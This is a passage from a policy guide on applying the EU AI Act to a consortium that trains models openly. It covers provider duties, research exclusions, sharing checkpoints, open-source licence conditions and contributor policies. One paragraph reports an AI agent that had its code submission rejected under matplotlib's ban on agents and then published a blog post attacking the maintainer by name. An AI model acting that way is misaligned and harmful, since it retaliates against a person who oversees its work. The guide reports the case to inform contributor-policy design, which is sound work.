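| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | PsycheFoundation |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone | 1Covenant |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone | Pluralis Research |

INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, so the duties for model providers probably don't apply to them. For the other two, the account name is the obvious place to start looking for a provider.

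Participation in the Covenant run was open, but Covenant AI, the company behind it, would find it hard to argue that the model had no coordinator. Its team chose the training data, cut it into tokens and gave each participant a share. Each round, a validator program scored the participants' uploads and chose which went into the model. When fewer participants turned up than planned, the team changed the training schedule, and it did the final fine-tuning itself. *Covenant72B*, the paper Covenant AI published with the weights, reports more than 20 participants. They resemble the consortium's cloud company before it started selling access. Two of the paper's nine authors work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, but writing a paper about a model doesn't place it on the market.

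Covenant AI owes the duties only if its release was a commercial activity. If it was, the company can't use the extra time allowed for older models, because the training run began on 12 September 2025.

Covenant AI's later quarrel with Bittensor shows why a project shouldn't rely on its infrastructure to settle who is responsible. In April 2026, the company announced that it was leaving the network and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of holding the real authority over it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Steeves denied one of the charges, that he had suspended payments to the company's part of the network, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right, leaving the network would not end a provider's duties for a model it had already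 released.

Avraham and colleagues make a stronger claim about Pluralis-8B: no single entity owns or orchestrates the machines, and no party ever holds all the weights. But a single gatekeeping service checked the software of every machine that wanted to join, assigned it a slice and controlled how fast newcomers entered. Pluralis also hosted the services that saved copies during training, so it looks like a coordinator in the Commission's terms. Avraham and colleagues hope that future models will stay in slices that nobody can extract, so that contributors keep the value of what they built. Such a model could still reach the market through an API, and the AI Office would then ask who was offering the API under their name.

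Sometimes distributed training hardly complicates the question of who is responsible. Nous Research fine-tuned its Hermes 4.3 model entirely on Psyche, a network of machines in scattered data centres, and released it as part of its own flagship series. Nous started from another developer's model, Seed-OSS-36B, so whether it is the provider depends on the one-third test for modifiers.

### Settling it before training starts

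The consortium can avoid most of these arguments by signing a short agreement before the first training run. The agreement should name the foundation as coordinator and provider, and give it sole control of the publishing account. Members should promise not to supply the model to anyone, or use it to make decisions about people, before the foundation releases it. The agreement should also name a successor, because the Commission expects a provider to keep applying its copyright policy for the model's whole life, and foundations sometimes close. A group with no legal entity could ask an existing non-profit or university to act as coordinator and provider.

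Such an agreement doesn't bind the Commission, which will look at what people actually did. If the foundation is coordinator only on paper while a university makes every decision, the agreement will carry little weight. But it is good evidence when it matches the facts, and it gives the foundation a claim against a member that supplied false information.

Each contributor should also sign a shorter document. Software projects commonly use a *contributor licence agreement*, a contract granting the project rights in the work, or a *developer certificate of origin*, a line added to each change in which the contributor certifies the right to submit it. A model project needs a similar signed document for data, listing the source, the date of collection, the licence and any objection from the website's owner. Compute donors should provide logs of the chips and hours used, and evaluators should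 provide their test settings and results. The foundation should collect all this before release, while contributors are still easy to reach.

Distributed runs can produce some of these records automatically. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the Covenant project, describes time-stamped records of contributions that the project uses to allocate rewards. To catch people who copied others' work, the validator also tested whether each participant's update improved the model more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. These records and tests give a provider useful evidence of what went into the model, but not proof, because the validator tested only some participants each round, on small samples, and a blockchain account need not reveal who owns it.

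### Contributions written by AI tools

Signing a contribution implies that a person wrote it, or at least understands it. Programmers now use AI agents that can write and submit changes with little supervision, but an agent can't certify anything. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares how six open-source organisations deal with this. It scores each organisation's policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and reviewers' workload, for a maximum of 30.

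| Organisation | Human oversight | Licensing | Enforcement | Total | Bans autonomous agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM (compiler tools) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 20 | Yes |
| matplotlib (charts) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 18 | Yes |
| OpenInfra (cloud software) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 | No |
| SymPy (algebra) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Apache Software Foundation | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Linux Foundation | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | No |

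The columns are more informative than the totals. The two big foundations wrote detailed advice on copyright and licences and none on human review, probably because lawsuits worry them most. SymPy and matplotlib did nearly the reverse, because their volunteers were overwhelmed by poor submissions. The consortium would need both kinds of rule, since it has volunteer reviewers and must also have a copyright policy.

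In February 2026, an AI agent using the name crabby-rathbun submitted code to two of the projects with AI policies, matplotlib and SymPy. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the submission under the project's ban on agents, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. SymPy had adopted its policy only weeks earlier. Its contributors flagged the submission, but the policy was written for people using AI tools and had no rule for an agent acting alone.

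The scores need some caution. Manita proposed the amendment that would have closed SymPy's gap, and the project did not adopt it, so he is grading a dispute he took part in. He and Amari admit that independent coders should repeat the scoring before anyone treats it as stable. They also credit LLVM with requiring contributors to answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI, but the wording they quote is milder: contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". All six organisations also make ordinary software, in which a bad line of code can be found and deleted, whereas there is no simple way to remove the effect of a bad document from a model that has trained on it.

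Still, the consortium could borrow most of a policy from these six. OpenInfra requires a label on each contribution that separates work generated by AI from work that AI only assisted, adapting Apache's voluntary label from 2023. The consortium could also adopt LLVM's rule that a named person must read everything before submitting it and be able to explain it, and matplotlib's ban on agent accounts, with the threat of removal. For training data, the label should also name the model that generated the text, because the foundation may have to count the compute.

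None of the six limits how much anyone can submit. Manita and Amari found no such limit in any policy or regulatory framework they examined. They give the example of curl, a widely used download tool, whose maintainer ended a paid bug-reporting programme after reports rose to about eight times the normal rate and none of them proved genuine. Banning agents would not have been enough, since people can also submit machine-written reports under their own names. With a limit of two open submissions per volunteer, the consortium's reviewers would never have more than 600 waiting.

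## Developing and testing in public before the official release

The consortium's agreement sets out who is responsible for a model after its release. The AI Act mostly does not apply to the months of training and testing before then, because of two exclusions in Article 2. Developers can rely on these exclusions more easily if they keep the model private until release.

### Two exclusions for research and development

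Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models, or to their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. *Putting into service* means supplying a system directly to a deployer for its first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. If one of the consortium's universities trained a model to study how children learn verb tenses and ran it only in its own laboratory, the Act would not apply.

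Under the sole-purpose condition, a model that may also end up in a product doesn't qualify, because Recital 25 rules out product-oriented work. The consortium's two models are excluded because the cloud company plans to sell access to them. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wernick and Meding (2026) add that researchers who work with companies may not be able to tell in advance when a project stops being purely scientific. They also cite commentary that accepts some work at a company unit such as Google Health as scientific research, so the employer alone doesn't decide whether work counts as scientific.

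Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The developer's motive is irrelevant, so the exclusion applies equally to universities and to companies preparing commercial products. It ends when the developer first supplies the system or model, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

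The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 109 adds that people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research need not comply with the provider duties. For systemic-risk models, recital 97 is narrower and excuses only those used purely for research, development and prototyping before release. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not bind them.

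Developers have less freedom to work privately on a model as big as the consortium's large one. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the main pre-training run, and it expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. The duty to notify begins even before the run. These early duties are hard to reconcile with a definition that does not count a model still in development as a general-purpose model. The duties and the definition are consistent only if the duties start early for developers who intend to release their models, and the consortium should assume that the duties do start early.

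The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves both exclusions unchanged, though it changes other paragraphs of Article 2. Companies and researchers have asked for clearer guidance on applying the exclusions, especially in pre-clinical research and product development, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal, lists this request alongside guidance that the Commission planned to develop during 2026.

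### Testing on real people

Under the Act, a developer conducts a real-world test when it tries a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers a start-up testing its recruitment tool on invented applications, but not an employer trying the same tool on 200 real applicants.

Article 60 allows the developer of a high-risk system such as this one to run the test at any time before release, alone or with a prospective deployer, under a real-world testing plan. Participants must generally give informed consent, and a test may last up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. The bans on certain AI practices still apply during a test.

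The 2026 amendments widened this route. Article 60 used to cover only the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and now also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow tests of AI in a further group of products, including machinery, if they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

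Open projects are more likely to run into a simpler problem when they seek public feedback. A team may put an unfinished model on a public chat page and call it a beta test. Releasing a model inside a chatbot can place it on the market, so the test can end the exclusion, just as uploading the model can.

### Why secrecy makes the exclusions easier to use

Suppose a company and the consortium each train the same 40-billion-parameter model for 28 days, then spend three months testing and correcting it. The company keeps its model internal, and Article 2(8) covers all four months.

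The consortium uploads a checkpoint every evening. The run adds about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so the first checkpoint is just under the Commission's 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model and the second is well over it. A first upload to a public repository can place a model on the market, so if the upload is part of a commercial activity, the foundation probably becomes a provider on the second evening, with 26 days of training left.

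The foundation could reply that a model two days into training doesn't meet the definition, because it can't competently do a wide range of tasks. That argument might work on the second evening but not for long. Because the Commission treats all stages of a model's development as one model, the exclusion would not apply again to the next checkpoint. The rest of the training and all the testing would then involve a model already on the market.

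For the small model, this is less of a burden than it may seem. If the licence qualifies as open source, the foundation mainly has to provide a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. It should have the policy before it collects any data. The summary is harder, since the team would have to describe the training content while still deciding what to include.

The problem is also limited to weights. Training data, code, logs and test scores are not a model, so publishing them does not supply one. An open project can therefore publish nearly everything except the weights from the first day without losing the exclusion, although copyright and privacy law still apply to the data.

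### Publishing a model with a conference paper

Wernick and Meding argue that ordinary academic habits can cause the same problem. Their argument runs like this:

1. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models with their papers, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face.
2. Some of this material may fall into categories that the Act regulates. Their examples include BLOOM and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public database of face photographs.
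3. A researcher or a university can be a provider.
4. Offering a model for download can place it on the market even if the download is free.
5. Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not publishing it. Uploading is also hard to describe as part of the research itself, because the Oxford dictionary defines research as systematic investigation, and researchers can complete an investigation without uploading anything.
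6. Article 2(8) stops at the first supply, so the upload ends that protection too, possibly for the whole project.

Wernick and Meding's reading of the two articles is convincing, but their assumption that an academic upload counts as supply is weaker, since the Act covers only commercial supply. They interpret "commercial" broadly enough to include professional activity. They argue that many high-risk uses are in the public sector, and that the Act would miss its purpose if public bodies escaped it by being non-commercial. But a public authority that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service has no commercial condition, so the Act can reach such an authority without a broad reading of "commercial".

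The argument also affects fewer papers than the title suggests. The high-risk duties apply to systems, and model weights alone are not a system. Wernick and Meding themselves suggest publishing only the model as one way to reduce the risk. Most models that accompany papers are also too small to count as general-purpose. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold for general-purpose models. An online demo is riskier because it can count as a system, and a demo that recognizes emotions or screens CVs could fall into a banned or high-risk category.

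Wernick and Meding warn that those who do become providers face the same requirements as companies like Meta and Google. That is true for high-risk systems but exaggerated for an openly licensed general-purpose model without systemic risk, whose provider is exempt from most of the documentation, as they acknowledge elsewhere. They also conclude that conferences require authors to publish their models, although they say only that NeurIPS encourages it. An author worried about the Act can usually submit the paper without releasing the weights, though other researchers will find the results harder to reproduce.

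They answer several objections, including that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom. They reply that the legislators addressed this through the exclusions, but that these do not fit how the field works. Recital 109 gives researchers a better argument. It excuses people who develop general-purpose models for scientific research and, unlike the other exclusions, does not stop applying when the model is released. A university team that publishes a language model with a paper could rely on it, though only as an aid to interpretation. The consortium could hardly do so while one of its members sells access.

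Wernick and Meding concede that research organisations are an unlikely target for enforcement. They expect the harm to come from university lawyers who advise against publishing because the rules are unclear, and they estimate a more than 50% chance that the Act will influence research. They base this on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which caused problems for medical research that took several years to become apparent. The comparison is reasonable, but the figure is their guess. They want the EU to state when academic publishing triggers the Act and whether a disclaimer can restrict a published model to research use.

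### Four ways to share an unfinished checkpoint

Suppose the small model is halfway through training, at 5 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its scores in Finnish have dropped and the team doesn't know why. It can share the checkpoint in four ways, which have different scientific effects:

| Way of sharing | What the project gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Privately, among members | Quick checks by people who know the data | Outsiders can't repeat the tests or notice what members missed |
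| Gated access for 50 named testers | Finnish speakers and other outside experts | Other researchers can't check the testers' findings |
| Public download with a research-only licence | Any researcher can study the model | Companies can't try it in products, and faulty copies stay in circulation |
| Full publication under Apache 2.0 | Anyone can study, fine-tune or build on the model | Faulty copies stay in circulation and may end up in products |

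Private sharing is the safest option legally. The members are developing the model, so Article 2(8) covers their tests, but this applies only if the recipients are working on the model. The European Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market, so the foundation can't give the checkpoint to a company to build with and call that testing.

Whether a gated checkpoint falls under the pre-market exclusion depends on who can get access. If 50 named testers agree to test the checkpoint, report back and delete it, the arrangement is close to private sharing. The exclusion then likely applies, but this is not certain because the Commission's examples mention only public repositories. If anyone can get access by giving a name and accepting the terms, the checkpoint is public in practice. The Commission accepts user verification in an open-source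 release, provided that it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A checkpoint with access open enough for the open-source exemption therefore probably does not qualify for the pre-market exclusion.

A research-only licence is legally the worst of the four options for this project. Wernick and Meding make a similar suggestion, that researchers declare scientific research to be the intended purpose, but they doubt that this is enough for a general-purpose model. The Commission does not accept research-only terms as open source, so if the download counts as placing the model on the market, the foundation must provide the full technical documentation, which it could have avoided with Apache 2.0. Article 2(6) wouldn't help either, because the consortium also has commercial plans for the model.

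Full publication makes the foundation's position clearer, but it ends the pre-market exclusion if the supply is commercial. The foundation needs to have its copyright policy and a training summary ready on the day of publication and keep both up to date as training continues. A team with good records could manage this.

The consortium can get most of the scientific benefit with less legal trouble by publishing data, code, logs and scores during training and all the checkpoints on release day. Researchers who study how a model learns would still get every stage, a few months later. They would lose the chance to find the cause of the Finnish problem while the team could still correct it easily, but a small group of named testers is probably enough for that.

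The large model needs more caution. It passes 10^25 FLOP on about day 23 of its 112-day training run, and after that the open-source exemption is unavailable. If the foundation published a checkpoint from day 10, it might argue that this was an ordinary open release because the checkpoint was under the threshold. Thirteen days later, the same model would have systemic risk, and other people would already have copies. The weights should stay private until the foundation has assessed the risks. The Commission encourages informal contact with its AI Office during training, so the foundation can ask beforehand whether a planned test would count as a release.

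### Regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a controlled environment in which a developer builds and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release. The developer and the authority first agree on a plan. Article 57 of the Act protects a participant from fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, but the participant remains liable for any damage its tests cause.

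The European Parliament and Council gave member states an extra year to set up regulatory sandboxes. Each must now have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and several countries may share one. The amended Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. It would be for the systems that the office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model. If a sandbox project includes real-world tests, the sandbox plan must cover them, so the developer no longer needs a separate testing plan.

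Sandboxes are for AI systems, so a foundation that only publishes weights has little to test in one. If the foundation built its own chat assistant on the small model, it could apply to the EU sandbox once one exists. The cloud company's assistant would need a national sandbox, because a different organisation made the model. A sandbox would not protect a public checkpoint, since it covers only the period before release.

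Small and medium-sized enterprises get priority in the EU sandbox. EU rules define an enterprise as an organisation engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so if the foundation claimed priority as a small enterprise, it would weaken any argument that its releases are non-commercial. Wernick and Meding propose giving research organisations the same privileges as small companies, which would remove this problem for the universities.

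The start-up building a recruitment tool on the small model has more to gain, because in a national sandbox it could try the tool on real applicants under supervision. The consortium would also benefit if the start-up reported where the model failed, but the foundation should ask for these reports before the start-up agrees on its plan with the authority.

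## Choosing a licence and a release package that count as open source

When testing ends, the foundation has to choose the terms on which it publishes the small model. If the release meets the conditions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act, the EU's open-source exemption frees the foundation from three obligations. The conditions concern the licence, the information that the developer publishes with the weights, and payment.

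### What the exemption removes

An exempt provider doesn't have to write the technical documentation on training and testing that the authorities can ask for, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary because, as the European Commission points out, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

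The large model can't qualify for the open-source exemption under any licence, because it has systemic risk. For the small model, the exemption saves only a modest amount of work, since a serious project writes most of the waived documentation for its own use.

### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the exemption is unavailable.

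The European Commission explains each right. *Access* means anybody can obtain the model without paying. *Use* means the developer promises not to enforce its intellectual property against users or charge them. *Modification* means anyone can alter the model freely, and *redistribution* means they can pass on the original or an altered version. Someone who fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model can therefore sell the result under closed terms.

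The developer may attach a few conditions. It can require credit and ask people to keep its copyright notice. It can also choose *share-alike* terms (programmers call the strong form *copyleft*), under which anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must do so on the same or comparable terms. The Commission gives four examples of clauses that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
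- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users
- requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Safety restrictions are the hardest to judge. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final text allows a developer to prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate to the risk and use objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups.

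The consortium could probably forbid using the small model to make nerve agents. A ban on all medical use would probably fail, because it would stop the hospital group's fine-tuning as well as any sale of fake diagnoses. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a type of licence that lists forbidden uses, which in BLOOM's case include giving medical advice. A ban on military use might or might not be acceptable, because it would forbid both choosing targets and translating letters in an army hospital.

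The guidelines are also slightly inconsistent. In one paragraph the Commission accepts only attribution and share-alike terms as restrictions on use, but a few paragraphs later it also accepts safety terms. The later paragraph is more specific, so it should prevail, but a developer who wants certainty can leave safety terms out.

### What has to be public

The developer must publish the weights, information on the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected) and information on its usage. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system, such as instructions, tools and infrastructure.

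For the small model, this could be a few pages explaining that the model reads and writes text, that its Finnish is weak if the team never fixed it, and that it needs a server with more than 80 gigabytes of working memory. The pages would also give the recommended settings. The start-up building a recruitment tool would then have much of the information the foundation would otherwise have had to prepare for it. It would not learn how the foundation trained and tested the model, which it may want to know when the high-risk rules apply to its tool.

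Training data, training code and test results are not on the list, so a company can withhold all three and still qualify as long as it publishes the training summary.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative requires more, since its definition also covers the training code and data. Under version 1.0, published in October 2024, a developer that withholds some data must still give enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must list the public data and say where to get it. For data they can't share, they must describe where it came from and how they selected and filtered it.

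The Initiative allows no limits on the purpose of use, so a safety clause that the Commission accepts would fail the Initiative's test. It also doesn't consider training compute, so the large model could be open source by its definition and still get no exemption.

When the Initiative tested the definition on existing models, Olmo and Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. It thought BLOOM would probably pass under a different licence.

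Critics attacked the definition from both sides. The Free Software Foundation argued that a machine-learning application is not free unless its training data is also free. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another free-software charity, thought the Initiative had weakened the meaning of "open source". Source code is what a programmer needs to change a program, and the equivalent for a model arguably includes the training data. A skilled person with only a description of the data would have to gather it again and pay for the training, and would end up with a somewhat different model.

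The main argument against requiring developers to publish all their training data is that they often can't do so legally. EU law lets them copy web pages for training if the owner hasn't objected, but it doesn't let them republish those pages. The legal barrier is even clearer for hospital records. If a definition required all the data, only models trained on freely licensed text could meet it. Meta, by contrast, complained that the definition was too strict when it came out, and argued that no single definition of open-source AI exists.

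The critics are right that researchers need the data, as the Olmo experiments showed, but this need is a weaker reason to deny a developer the open-source label when the law forbids it to share the data. One compromise is to publish scripts that reconstruct the training data, as the developers of the first large Apertus model did, according to its Hugging Face page, swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*. Web pages disappear, however, so a reconstruction in 2030 may not match the original. The OSAI Index assesses each component separately, including the model card, the description of the data and the licence, instead of giving a single verdict.

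Only the Commission's conditions affect the consortium's duties under the AI Act. Since the consortium already plans to publish its data and code, it can meet both tests by choosing a licence that does not restrict use.

### Six releases and their deciding clauses

A licence's name is a poor guide to whether it counts as open source. In the table below, DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Kimi K2 is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Devstral 2 is a coding model from the French company Mistral. The last column covers only the licence terms, not compute or payment.

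| Release | Terms | Deciding clause | Meets the Commission's licence conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | MIT | Anyone may use, copy, modify, distribute and sell it | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Users agree to obey the law | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Apache 2.0 and an acceptable-use policy | Users must accept the policy and share contact details | Probably |
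| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Modified MIT | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name | Probably |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Llama 4 Community License | Companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence | No |
| Devstral 2, 123 billion parameters (December 2025) | Modified MIT | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue get no rights | No |

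The usage policy in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds no restriction. Its full text, in OpenAI's *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, is two sentences long and asks users only to "comply with all applicable law", which they already had to do. gpt-oss still does not meet the Initiative's definition, because OpenAI did not release the training data or describe it in enough detail. The same is true of every other model in the table except Apertus.

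Kimi K2 and Devstral 2 both have a "modified MIT" licence, but only Kimi K2's is likely to count as open source. Moonshot AI requires large companies to show the model's name, which is a form of attribution, but not to pay or ask permission. An official could still object that this duty depends on the number of users, but the Commission's example of a disqualifying threshold is one that requires an additional licence. Mistral's clause bars large companies from using the model or its derivatives at all, so a large hospital group could not use Devstral 2 even for research. Devstral Small 2, a smaller version that Mistral released at the same time under Apache 2.0, does qualify.

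Meta's user cap keeps its licence from counting as open source under the guidelines, because the licence does not give the right to everyone. This is so even though the cap affects only a handful of companies and counts their users on the day that Meta releases the model, so a start-up that grows later stays within the licence. Llama 4's use policy also withholds the rights to multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text), which include the Llama 4 models, from people living in the EU and companies based there.

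Apertus is the most awkward case, since few projects disclose more. People who download it must accept the use policy and share their email address and username, according to swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model. The Commission accepts user verification but treats collecting personal data like charging for the model, unless the data serve only the model's security. The Apertus team releases new weights at least twice a year to deal with requests to delete personal data, and urges users to switch to them. Emailing users about those weights would have a good purpose, but that purpose is data protection more than security.

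Participants in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's public forum, debated the policy for the first generation of the model. One pointed to a clause requiring users to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL, the universities behind the model, which means covering their costs if someone sues over what a user did with it. The clause is neither an attribution requirement nor a safety restriction, so it is hard to fit into anything the Commission allows. Another participant thought the clause might not matter much, because someone who accepted the policy could pass the model on under Apache 2.0 alone, and the next person would not be bound by the policy.

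Whether that works may depend on how the extra terms bind people. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since nobody writes them by hand. If it doesn't, a use policy is only a contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites Henderson and Lemley, who consider many terms of use for AI more legally fragile than conditions in the licence itself. Some people pass the terms on voluntarily. The user andreasmartin published *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a text-only conversion of the model, and asks everyone who downloads it to accept the same policy.

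### What happens to licences after release

Most models on Hugging Face have no clear licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the metadata of 1,627,519 models. Their breakdown by type of licence covers 605,367 models (37%), including 81,896 listed as unknown, so about 32% of all the models collected have an identifiable licence. A later paper by the same group quotes a similar estimate, that 65.0% of models lack a recognisable licence tag. A developer that publishes weights without a licence keeps all its rights by default, and the model can't qualify for the exemption.

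Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 made up 62.8% of the licences in that breakdown, and licences written for AI, such as RAIL and Llama's, made up 19.0%. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that models with unrestricted licences are getting a smaller share of downloads, mostly losing it to models whose licences include acceptable-use policies.

In their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues then traced models to the software that used them. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that mentioned any of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". Since a name can also appear in a comment, they analysed the structure of each file to check that the code loaded the model. They then compared the licences in each application's files with the model's licence, using a table of compatible licences that they had extended to cover AI licences.

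Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) were judged to break the model's terms. In 84.9% of the flagged links, the model had an AI licence and the application had a permissive one. Choosing another licence for the application would have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the study treated AI licences. The rate was 3.2% under a European Commission compatibility table, which has no rules for such licences. Without the links from an AI licence to a permissive licence, the study's own rate would fall to 5.3%. Many of these links may not be violations. An application often loads a Llama model by name with a single line of code, while the weights stay on Hugging Face, where users accept Meta's terms themselves. The programmer's MIT licence then covers the programmer's own code. The study didn't separate these applications from ones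 that include the weights. It does show that someone who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn about restrictions on the model.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one item without a declared licence. Among chains with licences throughout, permissive terms lasted from the dataset to the application 95.1% of the time, while every type of licence with stronger obligations lasted less than 7% of the time. The contrast is partly a coincidence, because 90.6% of application licences in the 2025 data were permissive. A permissive dataset would therefore usually end up in a permissively licensed application even if no programmer had looked at its terms. The low figures for the other licences are more informative. For example, StarCoder, a code-writing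 model, has a licence that forbids certain uses, and of the 321 applications in the study that used it and declared a licence, 314 had dropped that type of licence.

This evidence weakens the case for putting safety terms in the consortium's licence. A list of forbidden uses might give the foundation grounds to sue violators, but most people who build on the model's derivatives would never see the list.

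Fine-tuners also change licences. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 pairs of an original model and its fine-tuned version, and found different licences in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive terms, such as those of Llama or Google's Gemma, towards permissive ones. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet the most common changes were to Apache 2.0 and MIT. A fine-tuner can't grant rights that Meta or Google withheld, so a new licence label on a Llama derivative shouldn't qualify it for the exemption.

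The consortium trains its models from scratch, so it can choose its own licence, but it should check the licences of its training data first. *Don't Trust the Label* gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that is labelled Apache 2.0 and used by 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. Courts haven't settled whether a dataset's share-alike terms bind a model trained on it. The foundation already asks for the licence of every source on its contributor forms, so it can at least find such datasets before training starts.

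Leaving out the licence text or copyright notice is a common mistake that is much easier to avoid. Jewitt and colleagues' paper on permissive-washing examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Only 4.2% came with the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications with such labels, 74.2% had both. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 releases from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, 7 were complete.

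Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may fall outside the licence if the licence text and copyright notice are missing. That may be too pessimistic, since anyone can look up the standard text named in the label, and a court would probably hold the developer to it. The missing copyright notice is a more practical problem, because without it users can't tell whom to credit. Even among links from models with both files to applications, only 5.75% preserved the notice.

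The foundation can prepare a complete package for the small model in a few days:

- the weights, with the full text of Apache 2.0 in a file called LICENSE
- a copyright notice naming the foundation, with contributor agreements to back it up
- a matching licence tag in the Hugging Face metadata
- a description of the architecture, and a usage page covering inputs, outputs, capabilities, limitations and setup
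- the training code, and either the data or scripts to rebuild it, with a description of whatever the foundation can't share
- the parameter and token counts, so that fine-tuners can work out whether they become providers

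## Telling free release from commercial supply

Publishing a complete package under Apache 2.0 doesn't settle whether the foundation is doing business under EU law. A free release can still count as commercial supply under the AI Act, and if it does, the foundation is a provider. It then keeps the open-source exemption only if it doesn't monetise the model, which is a separate test. EU rules on open-source AI systems, cybersecurity and defective products each define the boundary between free and commercial supply differently, so the same release can be commercial under one rule and not under another.

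### Commercial activity without a price

The AI Act does not define "commercial activity". The term comes from general product law, and the Commission interprets it using its handbook on that law, the Blue Guide. A supplier acts commercially when it provides goods in a business-related context. Officials decide this case by case, considering the product, the supplier's intentions and how regularly it makes releases. Non-profits can also act commercially if they work in such a context.

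A supermarket acts commercially when it hands out free cheese, unlike a neighbour who gives away spare courgettes. The foundation falls between the two. It is a non-profit and charges nothing, but it plans more than one release, its model is suited to commercial products, and one of its members, a cloud company, will sell access as soon as the weights are public. An official could reasonably conclude that the release has a business-related context. The foundation could reply that the cloud company's plans are not its own.

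The sensible reading of the European Commission's guidelines is that uploading is one way of supplying a model, as an API is, and that whether the supply is commercial is a separate question. The guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include the first upload to a public hub for direct download, with no mention of commerce. Taken alone, that example would make any doctoral student who uploaded a large enough model a provider. But the Commission adds that the examples must be read together with the Act's definitions, which require a commercial activity. The Commission's decision to disregard academic research models when it set the 10^23 threshold also supports this reading.

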